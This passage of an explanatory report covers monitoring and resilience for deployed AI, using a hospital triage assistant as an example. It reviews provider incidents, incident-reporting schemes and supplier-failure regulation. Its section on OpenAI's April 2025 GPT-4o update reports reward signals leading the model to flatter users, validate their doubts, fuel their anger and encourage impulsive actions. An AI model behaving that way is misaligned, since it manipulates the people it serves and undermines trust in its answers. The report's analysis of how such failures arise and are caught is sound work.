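Changed inputs are the most familiar cause. If the hospital buys a new brand of monitor that reads oxygen two points too high, every patient looks slightly healthier in the data. Engineers call this data drift. In concept drift, the numbers look the same but their meaning changes. Beta blockers, a common type of heart drug, can keep the pulse slow even in someone who is seriously ill. If more of the hospital's patients take them, a normal pulse becomes less reassuring than it was in the training data.

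Other causes come from the provider, which may replace the model, retrain it or change its settings, sometimes without telling the hospital. Even if the model stays the same, a fault can appear in the serving software, the programs that pass each request to the model and turn its calculations into an answer.

The hospital can detect such changes with a fixed test set, a collection of past cases that it regularly sends through the live assistant. Because these inputs stay the same, a change in the scores suggests a change on the provider's side. On 500 cases, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92% means only 15 more errors, which could just about be chance if the hospital drew new cases each time. With the same cases, staff can see which scores changed, once they know how much the scores normally vary between runs.

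Comparing scores with later outcomes takes longer but covers real patients. Suppose the department sees 20 urgent patients a day and the assistant misses 5% of them, or seven a week. If the miss rate doubled, staff who check which low-ranked patients later needed intensive care would probably notice within a couple of weeks, since at the usual rate a week with 14 or more misses would happen less than once a year. But when a nurse corrects a wrong ranking in time, the patient's outcome looks fine, so the hospital also has to record nurses' corrections.

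Input statistics are the quickest check. Software can count missing readings, compare this month's average age with last year's, and flag an oxygen value that has not moved for twenty minutes, so it could catch the frozen feed during the same shift. But these statistics do not measure whether the scores have got worse, and a flu outbreak would also trigger alerts.

| Cause | Fixed test set | Statistics on inputs | Later outcomes |
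|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | No | Yes, often within hours | Yes, after days or weeks |
| Concept drift | No | Usually not | Yes |
| The provider changes the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fault in the serving software | Only if the test requests pass through the faulty part | No | Yes, if it affects enough patients |

### Releasing an update in stages

Updates introduce many faults, so engineers release each update gradually. The new version can first run in the background, scoring every patient while the screen shows only the old version's scores. If the two versions disagree on 3% of 200 patients a day, a senior nurse can review those six cases.

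The next stage is a canary release, in which a small share of live traffic, perhaps one in a hundred users of a website, gets the new version. This works badly inside a single emergency department, because patients scored by different versions would be ranked on the same waiting list, and a 7 from one version may not mean the same as a 7 from the other. The provider could instead give the new version to one hospital first.

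The small group must still be large enough to reveal a problem. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 4%, the provider needs about 1,140 patients on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A department with 200 patients a day sees that many in six days, but would need eight weeks to reach that number if only a tenth of its patients were in the group.

The hospital and the provider should agree on stop conditions before the release, when there are no results yet to explain away. They might stop immediately if the new version ranks any patient with oxygen saturation below 90% as non-urgent, or if nurses start moving patients up the list twice as often as usual. They also need to keep the old version available, with the settings and data formats it depends on, and someone must have practised switching back to it.

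### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this entirely to faults in the infrastructure that serves the models.

From 5 August, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made these errors far more common, and in the worst hour they affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

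A user who reached a wrong server was also likely to stay on it, so averages did not show how badly those users were affected. If a provider served 125 equally busy hospitals and one was stuck on a faulty server all night, only 0.8% of the provider's requests would be affected. Its overall figures would hardly change, even though every score at that hospital would be suspect.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers caused Claude to produce occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code.

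The remaining fault was exposed by a repair. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the serving software then picks from the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely option, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. That bug sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on details such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

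Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small canary groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because few test requests would have been affected. In early August, an average of four requests in a 500-case test would have gone to the wrong servers.

Users noticed first and began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not initially distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to the servers.

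Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added tests for stray characters. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. This is probably the most important change, because a test on a separate copy can't reveal a routing fault in the live system.

Anthropic also reported the problem on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), and marked it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. This was a welcome exception, since status pages usually cover outages. But a hospital can't count on such notices being clear. When OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, its first update did not specify whether answers were slow, missing or wrong.

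### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

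Before the launch, tests on stored questions generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it released the update because of the users' positive response.

That user trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in both. A canary release gives little protection if its stop conditions measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's specification for model behaviour has a whole section on avoiding sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025), but no launch test enforced it.

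The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday users' feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An emergency department could not wait that long, so it would need to use its fallback during the switch.

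OpenAI decided to add tests for flattery and to announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. That commitment would have helped in April if managers had acted on it, but they would have had to delay a popular update because a few testers were uneasy, which they declined to do.

### Similar failures in 2026

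Anthropic had another run of complaints in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product built around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten long waits. It explained the change to users, but many found the tool less intelligent.
- On 26 March, it tried to save computing by deleting old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.
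- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the quality of code.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public one. Weeks of testing the instruction to keep answers short had shown no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. Stella Laurenzo, a user outside the company, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. According to InfoQ, the symptoms she described closely match Anthropic's account, although it doesn't confirm every claim.

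Anthropic had promised in 2025 to test its live systems continuously, but users again noticed new faults before the company did. These faults were in Claude Code, so a test that sent requests straight to the model would have missed them. For the same reason, a hospital should run its fixed test set through the software that its nurses use. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public build, to run broader tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to roll out more gradually any change that might reduce quality.

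The dates in the companies' accounts show how long each problem lasted.

| Problem | Released | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Bug in choosing the next piece of text | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 10 to 18 |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
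| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The GPT-4o update reached all users within two days, and the problem was obvious. The misrouting affected fewer than 1% of requests at first and lasted a month. Staged release has the same trade-off, because a fault that reaches fewer people does less harm but takes longer to notice. Anthropic knew about the lower reasoning default from the start, but it lasted longest because the company had judged it a good compromise.

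Restoring an old version may not remove a fault from later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mostly harmless example. A reward signal linked to a "Nerdy" personality gave models a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins again when they tested it. If a triage model learned a fault from its training, the provider would have to check every later version that shared that training.

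### From detection to a shared lesson

An incident process is an agreed routine for responding to a suspected failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed existing frameworks and found that they differ on what counts as an incident, what to monitor and what to report. Among the published safety policies of eleven AI developers, only about half described a dedicated system for responding to and investigating incidents, though the other developers may have unpublished ones.

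Detecting incidents takes people as well as software. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. For example, a nurse who sees an oxygen saturation reading of 97% for a patient who is turning blue should be able to flag it with one tap.

Staff should contain an incident without waiting to learn its cause. The nurse in charge switches to the fallback, and someone saves the logs before restarting the feed, since a restart may erase the evidence. Staff then reassess everyone the assistant ranked while the feed was frozen.

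The hospital reports the failure to the provider and, where the law requires it, to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues recommend an early report that marks each detail as known, estimated or unknown, followed by fuller reports. They point out that "end date" in the European Commission's reporting template is ambiguous, since it could mean when the fault ended or when its effects did. For example, the feed might recover at 3 a.m. while a wrongly ranked patient waits until 5 a.m.

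To find the cause of a problem, investigators need a dated record of every change to the model, its settings, its safeguards and the staff's procedures. In 2025, Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. The task is harder in a hospital because the provider tracks changes to the software while the hospital tracks changes to the monitors. Unless they combine their records, each may find no change on its own side and miss one on the other's.

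An incident investigation should lead to a design change. A hospital also has to readjust its low-confidence alarms after each model update. If the new model is generally more confident than the last, an alarm set to sound below 70% confidence may almost never sound, even if the model makes just as many mistakes.

Finally, the hospital and the provider should tell every other hospital that uses the assistant about the failure. Many failures are never shared because nobody was harmed and the law did not require a report. The public AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses like the systems other high-risk industries have.

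### What public incident databases contain

Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract and classify the responses to incidents in 9,705 entries from three databases, using one article per entry. The model found a response in 71% of the entries.

Popchanovska and colleagues added four groups of responses to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk: restrictions on a product, action by courts or regulators, financial remedies, and denial. The additions made up 37% to 42% of the responses, depending on the database. Denial accounted for just 288 of about 24,000 labels, but the category covers only denial or avoidance that an article explicitly reports. They treat denial separately because a company that denies a problem may delay the repair and prolong the harm.

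These figures are based on press coverage, and the press is more likely to report a lawsuit than a change to a server's settings. The study did not check whether companies carried out the measures they announced, or whether those measures worked. An engineer trying to prevent the next failure would learn more from the accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI, which identify the tests that failed, although the companies chose what to disclose.

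### A striking contrast with weak evidence behind it

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to examine whether organisations monitor their systems as regulators intend. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and used software to check the reports against several frameworks. In 77.1% of cases they found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act describes. The organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases.

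Twenty-one of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) counted as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is a strong indicator of compliance and plausibly contributes to it directly.

However, the study's compliance score for Article 72 depended partly on how the incident was discovered. If a company's own monitoring had caught a failure, that was itself evidence of monitoring, so the two groups would have scored very differently whatever else the companies did. A statistical test put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 0.1%, but the test cannot correct for this overlap. The gap was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%, on the study's broader measure, which is based on the NIST framework and also counts recalls, disclosure and accountability.

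An omission from a news report is also poor evidence that something was absent, because a journalist writing about a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to mention the company's monitoring plan. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise this for European data protection law, classifying 92.2% of the relevant incidents as having too little evidence to judge. The 77.1% is also not a rate of lawbreaking, because the AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

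The researchers warn that 24 incidents is a small sample, that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that failures caught and fixed internally often stay out of public databases. This last effect could be large. Automated monitors caught about 62% of the incidents in Microsoft's internal records, whereas internal monitoring accounts for 5% of the public sample. The two sets contain different kinds of failure, but a public database cannot show how often companies catch their own mistakes.

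### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has long had a way to learn from mistakes that never reach the news. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

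In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report errors and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

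Hospitals that use the same triage assistant are in a similar position to those two airlines. If one hospital discovers the frozen oxygen reading and warns only its own nurses, patients elsewhere remain at risk. An independent body could collect reports of such faults from nurses and engineers and alert every hospital that uses the product, without revealing who made the mistake.

It is much harder to show that reporting reduces accidents. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since the 1970s, but over the same decades airlines introduced ground-proximity warnings, collision-avoidance systems, better simulators and more reliable engines. There was no comparable group of airlines without a reporting system. Report counts are not good evidence either, because a rise may mean more errors or more willingness to admit them. The best evidence is from individual cases in which a report led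 someone to correct a confusing chart or procedure, but nobody can count the crashes these corrections prevented.

Reporting may also work less well for AI than for aviation, because errors can be harder to notice. A pilot who descends too low often finds out within seconds, but a nurse may never learn that the assistant ranked a patient too low. Hospitals would therefore still have to check later outcomes to find errors worth reporting.

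Researchers could test a reporting scheme by enrolling hospitals in random order over a year or two. Deaths would probably be too rare to compare, but researchers could measure how long a fault persists at other hospitals after the first one discovers it. If enrolled hospitals fixed the frozen feed within a week and those not yet enrolled took three months, that would be good evidence that the warnings led to repairs, though not that they saved lives.

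## Keeping a service running when an AI supplier fails

Even if hospitals learned of a fault in the triage assistant the day someone found it, they would still have to treat patients while the provider fixed it. Financial regulators have written unusually detailed rules for supplier failures, because banks buy much of their technology from outside suppliers and people still need to pay for food during an outage. The rules do not bind hospitals, but hospitals can use the same method.

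### Assuming that something will fail

Regulators call the approach operational resilience. It is based on the assumption that every system eventually fails, so a firm has to show that its customers will still get the service, or get it back soon enough. In the UK, a bank first names its important business services, such as card payments. For each one it sets an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it can accept. It then maps the people, software and suppliers the service depends on, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance during "severe but plausible" events. The transition period for these rules has ended, so firms must now be able to stay within their tolerances.

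An emergency department's important service is getting patients to a doctor in order of urgency, with or without the assistant. Its impact tolerance might be that no patient waits more than 15 minutes to be ranked. The map would include the monitors, the provider, the company whose servers the provider rents, and the nurses who can still sort patients by hand. For the test, managers could imagine the provider going down on a Friday evening in flu season with two nurses off sick.

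The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has imposed similar duties on financial firms since January 2025. A firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The EU AI Act generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident. DORA treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other technology, so a bank must already meet DORA's duties for that system, even though the AI Act's high-risk duties have been delayed.

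The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in DORA's first year. Two thirds caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions, which the authorities attribute largely to quick detection and response. They give no comparison with earlier years, so it is hard to tell how much DORA contributed. They also left out about 15% of incidents because the firms had not filed a final report by early February 2026, and these may include some of the hardest to fix.

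### Which suppliers regulators oversee

A single bank has little power to inspect a global cloud company. The UK Treasury can therefore designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators then oversee the supplier's services to the sector. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, Tech Monitor reports. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

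None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer. Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, but the oversight covers only services that the whole sector depends on. The Treasury's July announcement does not mention AI models.

The EU is in much the same position. In November 2025 its supervisors designated 19 critical technology providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The supervisors started with registers of financial firms' technology contracts and considered how easily firms could replace each provider, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They can now investigate and inspect these companies and issue recommendations to them. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials said on 2 December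 2026 that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the British Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. The cloud companies joined three months later. The Bank of England argues in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms do not yet use advanced AI in a way that endangers the whole system, but that the risks are likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". That is a reasonable case for not rushing, but designation involves gathering evidence and consulting the supplier, so regulators who wait until the danger is obvious will start late.

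A bank keeps its own duties even when a supplier is designated. It must still plan for the failure of any supplier, whether or not a regulator inspects that supplier.

### A good system that nobody can replace

Jonathan Shelby of the University of Oxford argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* (July 2026) that a firm can meet every requirement for trustworthy AI and still be badly exposed. Its system may be accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen, but if it is the firm's only means of delivering an important service, that service will stop when the provider goes offline or withdraws the model.

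NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for contingency plans, but an organisation can follow it without deciding how long a disruption its customers can tolerate.

Shelby blames the gap partly on how firms divide the work. One team reviews AI for accuracy and fairness, another plans for outages, and the two rarely share a list of systems. A model can pass its review without anyone recording that card payments now depend on it.

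He proposes a framework with five steps:

1. List every AI component that each important service relies on, including AI inside products bought from other companies.
2. Classify each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could manage without it.
3. Extend the impact tolerance to cover wrong outputs as well as downtime.
4. Give every component above the lowest tier a fallback, and practise using it.
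5. Add up the dependencies on each provider across all services.

For the second step, Shelby distinguishes three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could stay within its impact tolerance while running in reduced form or without AI. A component is irreducible if neither is possible. Combining these classes with criticality gives four tiers.

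| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Plan an exit, get assurances from the provider, tell the board and work on making the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the component and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch for critical services starting to use it |
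| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

The third step deals with silent degradation, which a tolerance measured only in minutes of downtime would miss. The emergency department could also treat the assistant as failed if it misses more than 8% of urgent patients in a week. Shelby concedes that such limits are much harder to monitor when a firm uses a model through an outside interface and the provider can change the model without notice.

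In the fourth step, Shelby argues that a written fallback plan protects a firm only if the firm also provides the people and money to run it. Staff who take over from the AI count as a fallback only if there are enough of them, they can still do the work without it, and they practise. If a hospital's emergency plan is to revert to manual triage, but half the nurses have never triaged without the AI assistant, Shelby would call the fallback fictional and the assistant irreducible. This fits the worry that people lose skills they no longer use, though the evidence on that is mixed.

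An organisation can be at serious risk from a supplier's failure even when no single use of AI looks alarming. A hospital might buy its triage assistant, X-ray software and discharge-letter tool from three vendors, then discover that all three send their data to the same company's model. Losing any one tool would be a nuisance, but if that model failed, the hospital could lose all three at once.

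The framework is still a proposal. Shelby illustrates it with stylised examples, and there are no outcome data yet on whether organisations using it have shorter or less harmful outages. Firms also assign the tiers by judgement rather than measurement, and they have a reason to label a component degradable, because Tier 1 means more work and a difficult conversation with the board.

### A bank that retires its old rules

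In one of Shelby's examples, a bank checks payments for signs of crime using a rules engine, software that applies fixed rules such as flagging any large first payment to a new account abroad. The bank then switches to a machine learning model and retires the rules engine.

The model is irreducible and falls into Tier 1 because the checks are critical and the bank now has no other way to perform them. If the model stops, the bank must either let payments through unchecked or hold them all. Reviewers who looked only at the model would probably miss this dependence, since the model may be better in every respect than the engine it replaced.

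Suppose the bank keeps the engine, updates its rules as criminals change their methods, and runs live payments through it for an hour every quarter. The same model is now degradable and falls into Tier 2. The bank no longer has to plan for a total loss, but it must decide how long it can run on the engine, and it must keep rehearsing the switch.

An example with invented numbers shows why the rehearsal matters. The bank handles 50,000 payments an hour. The model flags 0.4% of them, or 200, and the staff can check 250 an hour. After the switch, the cruder old engine flags 2%, or 1,000, so the queue grows by 750 an hour. If the impact tolerance is that no payment waits more than an hour for a check, payments flagged more than 20 minutes after the switch will breach it, even though the engine works perfectly.

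A one-hour exercise would reveal this. The bank could then prepare a shorter set of rules that covers only the riskiest payments. These rules would flag 0.5% of payments and give the staff 250 cases an hour. More small frauds would get through, which the bank might accept for an afternoon but not for a month. If the bank had kept the engine but never run it, the register would still show Tier 2, and the bank would discover the queue only during a real outage.

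The classification can also change without any decision about AI. Shelby describes a chatbot that answers customers' first questions, with a staffed call centre behind it. Every time managers shrink the call centre because the chatbot is doing well, they move the chatbot closer to Tier 1.

### What recent outages show about a second supplier

On the morning of 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's US infrastructure left Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland unable to process online banking or payments, according to IBTimes UK's *AWS Outage Affects Major UK Banks*. Pingoru's *Calls impacted due to AWS outage* (2025) records that Monzo, a British digital bank whose main platform also runs on AWS, reported trouble only with phone calls. The incident stayed open for nearly 24 hours, although Monzo saw signs of recovery within about 70 minutes, so an outage's listed length can be much longer than the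 disruption customers notice.

Monzo keeps a backup bank, Monzo Stand-in, on Google Cloud, but this may not be why Monzo saw little disruption during the AWS failure. There is no mention in the status notice of a switch to the backup, and Monzo's main platform may not have relied on the part of AWS that failed.

The backup had a clearer test on 19 August 2026, when technical problems disrupted Monzo's app and payments and the bank moved customers to Stand-in (Crowdfund Insider, *UK's Digital Bank Monzo Rolls Out Backup Banking Platform Following Outage*, 2026). The main platform runs about 3,000 services, while the backup runs 18 on entirely different code (FStech, *Monzo customers hit by multi-hour outage*). Slides by the Monzo engineer Lawson (2025) describe the backup as an extra layer of defence, "not a substitute for a reliable primary". The main platform continually sends copies of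 account data to the backup, but these can lag slightly behind. The backup can therefore approve payments without a fully up-to-date ledger, presumably at the risk that a few customers spend money they no longer have.

Press accounts of Monzo's outages suggest that the backup helps but has gaps. According to PYMNTS's *Monzo Steers Customers to Backup Bank Amid Technical Outage*, the bank told customers they could still pay by card, withdraw cash and make transfers, but the BBC noted that some could not use their cards. American Banker's *Two-hour outage hits Monzo banking services* describes one customer who could move savings but could see only the last four digits of virtual cards.

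Public records on AI services mostly cover how often suppliers fail, with little on how their customers coped. In Wu's registry of AI outages, Anthropic and OpenAI were each disrupted for between 5% and 6% of the time from January 2025 to October 2026. At 5.5%, a hospital that relied on one of them could face about 480 hours of disruption a year. If it could switch instantly to the other, and the two failed independently, that would fall to about 26 hours, when both were disrupted at once. If a tenth of each company's disruption came from a shared cause, it would be about 70 hours. All three figures are probably too high, because many incidents affect only one product.

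Two AI suppliers could well fail at the same time, whether from a shared cause or by coincidence. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down together, so a hospital that relied on any two of them would have lost both. No systematic study seems to have compared organisations that have one AI supplier with those that have two, so the case for a second supplier rests on reasoning about outages like this one and on a few examples from banking.

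### Why models are harder to swap than servers

Engineers can replace a broken server with any other that runs the same program and get the same results, but another company's model gives different results from the same patient data. As after an update, the old and new scores may not be comparable, and the hospital must readjust its alarm thresholds. The software would also have to rescore everyone in the waiting room before showing them in a single list. If the models are language models, the hospital may also have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit the old one. Its nurses know which patients the old model tends to underrate, but they don't know this about the new one.

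Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between the hospital's systems and the model, so that staff can change providers without rewriting everything. Shelby also recommends avoiding features that only one provider offers. With these measures the hospital can connect to a second model, but it must still test and adjust that model beforehand, and repeat the work when either provider releases an update. Avoiding special features can also mean accepting some loss of accuracy every day to prepare for the few days when a provider fails.

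Form3, the payments company among the newly designated suppliers, avoids the switch by running its services on several clouds at once. A hospital could similarly have two models score every patient, but it would pay for both all year, and the models would make some of the same errors. Monzo's approach may suit a small hospital better. Monzo's backup does much less than its main system, like the fixed rules that can stand in for triage scores.

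### Risks that no single organisation can see

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same triage provider, and 150 of them have signed up with the same backup provider, which has spare capacity for only 40. Each hospital rehearses the switch alone and finds that it works, and none can tell from its own records that the backup is oversubscribed. When the first provider fails, all 150 switch within minutes, and the backup provider slows down or fails, which also affects its regular customers.

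Similarly, in finance, many small banks belong to groups that share technology, and the European Supervisory Authorities found that one failure can lead to dozens of incident reports. Third parties accounted for almost a third of major incidents in 2025, but the authorities count one report per affected firm, so third parties' share of the underlying failures may be smaller. The number of reports is still the better measure for a supervisor concerned with the whole system, because it shows how far a failure spread.

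Two triage providers may also depend on the same supplier, by renting servers from the same cloud company or building on the same developer's model. A global technology outage struck on the day the EU published its list of critical providers, and Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that overseers may need to look at those providers' subcontractors. DORA's registers give supervisors a view across the sector that no bank has. But a developer may never appear in a bank's entry if the bank doesn't know that software it bought contains the developer's model.

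A supplier may also stop a service on purpose. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, reports that the Bank of England's financial stability committee regards frontier AI providers as a possible source of shared disruption. It adds that a precautionary shutdown of a widely used service could disrupt many firms at once. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model might well be right to withdraw it overnight, but its customers would need their fallbacks as urgently as in an accident.

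### The case for relying on large suppliers

Spreading work across many small suppliers or keeping it in-house can also lead to failures. Finextra's *Monzo develops backup bank to cover outages* reports that nine of the UK's top banks and building societies had at least 803 hours of technology outages in two years, an average of about 45 hours a year each. During a three-day disruption at Barclays, 56% of online payments failed because the bank's mainframe performed poorly. A large cloud company can afford spare data centres and overnight on-call specialists that a small hospital cannot.

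Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own system, which is down for about 44 hours a year, or 0.5% of the time, and a shared supplier would be down for only nine hours a year. Switching to the shared supplier would reduce total downtime from 4,400 hospital-hours a year to 900, and each hospital would individually be better off.

If the hospitals used separate systems that failed independently, five or more would be down at the same moment for only about an hour and a half a year, and ambulances could usually go elsewhere. With the shared supplier, all 100 are down for the same nine hours. The shared supplier is clearly the better choice if each hospital can manage on paper for nine hours without the assistant, but it may not be if the hospitals rely on sending patients to one another.

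The argument also depends on the large supplier actually being more reliable, which is doubtful so far for AI. Wu's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI show roughly ten times as many hours of disruption a year as the average for the nine banks. The two sets of figures count different things, and an AI service with one slow feature is not comparable to a bank whose customers cannot pay. Still, a hospital should not assume that an AI developer is as dependable as an established cloud company just because both are large.

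A hospital can choose the most reliable supplier it can find and keep a fallback that needs no supplier. The regional ambulance authority would still need to know how many emergency departments would switch to paper at the same time if a supplier failed.

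## Whether management standards and audits improve outcomes

A hospital would have a good chance of passing an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, if it rehearsed its paper procedure, tested its monitor feed and knew who may switch off the triage assistant. Its patients would probably be safer than most, with or without the certificate. If mainly careful hospitals seek certificates, certified hospitals will have better results even if the standard changes nothing, which researchers call a selection effect. To find out whether a framework reduces failures, researchers have to estimate how its adopters would have done without it.

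### What a matched comparison can show

Suppose certified hospitals make 28 serious triage errors per 10,000 patients, 44% fewer than the average of 50 at uncertified hospitals. Researchers then match each certified hospital with an uncertified one that had a similar size, staffing level and error rate in the years before certification.

| Errors per 10,000 patients | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
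| Certified hospitals | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Matched uncertified hospitals | 40 | 35 | −5 |

Errors at the matched hospitals fell by 5 without certification, perhaps because all hospitals bought better monitors. Errors at the certified hospitals would presumably also have fallen to 35 without certification, so certification lowered them by 7, or 20%. The other 15 errors in the original gap come from existing differences between hospitals that seek certification and those that don't. This method is called difference-in-differences.

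The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. If a new head of nursing applied for the certificate and also doubled the night staff, the calculation would count the effect of the extra nurses as an effect of the certificate. A hospital that applied after an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway. Several years of earlier data would help researchers spot the bad year but would not reveal the extra nurses.

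### Direct evidence on AI frameworks

No published study seems to have measured whether organisations that adopt ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework then have fewer AI failures. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies, mostly interviews, surveys or observations of people who work on AI. These methods can show how people work, but they reveal little about how often the resulting systems fail.

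Company surveys come closest to measuring outcomes. The technology company Infosys surveyed more than 1,500 executives, 95% of whom reported AI incidents in the previous two years, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* says that "leaders" in responsible AI can expect 39% lower financial losses from incidents. Only 2% of companies qualified as leaders, which is about 30 if each executive came from a different company. Infosys wrote the benchmark for leaders, and the executives reported their own incidents. A company that overlooks its failures would therefore also appear to have low losses.

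But the same Infosys survey found that the share of AI projects that ended in successful deployment fell from 24% to 21% as responsible-AI teams grew. Larger teams may stop more bad projects, or companies with large teams may attempt harder ones. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations or establish that good controls caused the lower losses.

A survey by the consultancy EY links real-time monitoring and oversight committees to far fewer risks. This is a little surprising, because a company that starts monitoring should at first notice more problems. Either monitoring soon prevents more problems than it reveals, or the companies that monitor were better run to begin with. EY and Infosys both sell advice on AI, which is another reason for caution.

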